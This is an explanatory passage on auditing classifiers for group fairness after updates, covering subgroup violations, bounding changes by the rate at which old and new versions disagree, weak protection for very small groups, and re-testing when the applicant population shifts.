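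In the paper's method, the owner instead describes the kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then looks for models of those kinds that preserve the audited property, such as the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. Weak auditing finds one such model, and strong auditing finds all of them. Both are possible with enough data if the owner's list of candidate models is finite.

A decision rule can keep the audited property and still be unfair if the audit was too narrow. For example, a rule that switched from accepting each person with a 50% chance to accepting only Black men and white women would still pass an audit that checked race and gender separately.

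A developer can check every subgroup at once by running the audited and new versions of a classifier on the same people and counting how often their answers differ. Among n people, changing one answer alters any subgroup's weighted violation by at most 1/n. If the versions disagree about 0.3% of people, no violation can have risen by more than 0.003. A classifier that passed with a largest violation of 0.006 would still meet a limit of 0.01. This method works for both statistical parity and false positive rates, and it doesn't require true labels or a search over subgroups.

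The developer has to compare each update with the audited version, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one. This comparison gives little protection to very small groups. If a group makes up 0.3% of the population, an update could reverse the decision for every member while changing only 0.3% of all decisions.

Fairness can also change even if the classifier stays the same. A lender that opens branches in a new region will receive different applicants, and an old audit provides little information about them. Auditors therefore need to repeat the test on recent applicants even if the classifier hasn't been updated. If it has been updated, running the previously audited version on the same applicants helps to identify the cause of a violation. If both versions now have a large violation, the applicants have probably changed. If only the new version does, the update caused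 it.
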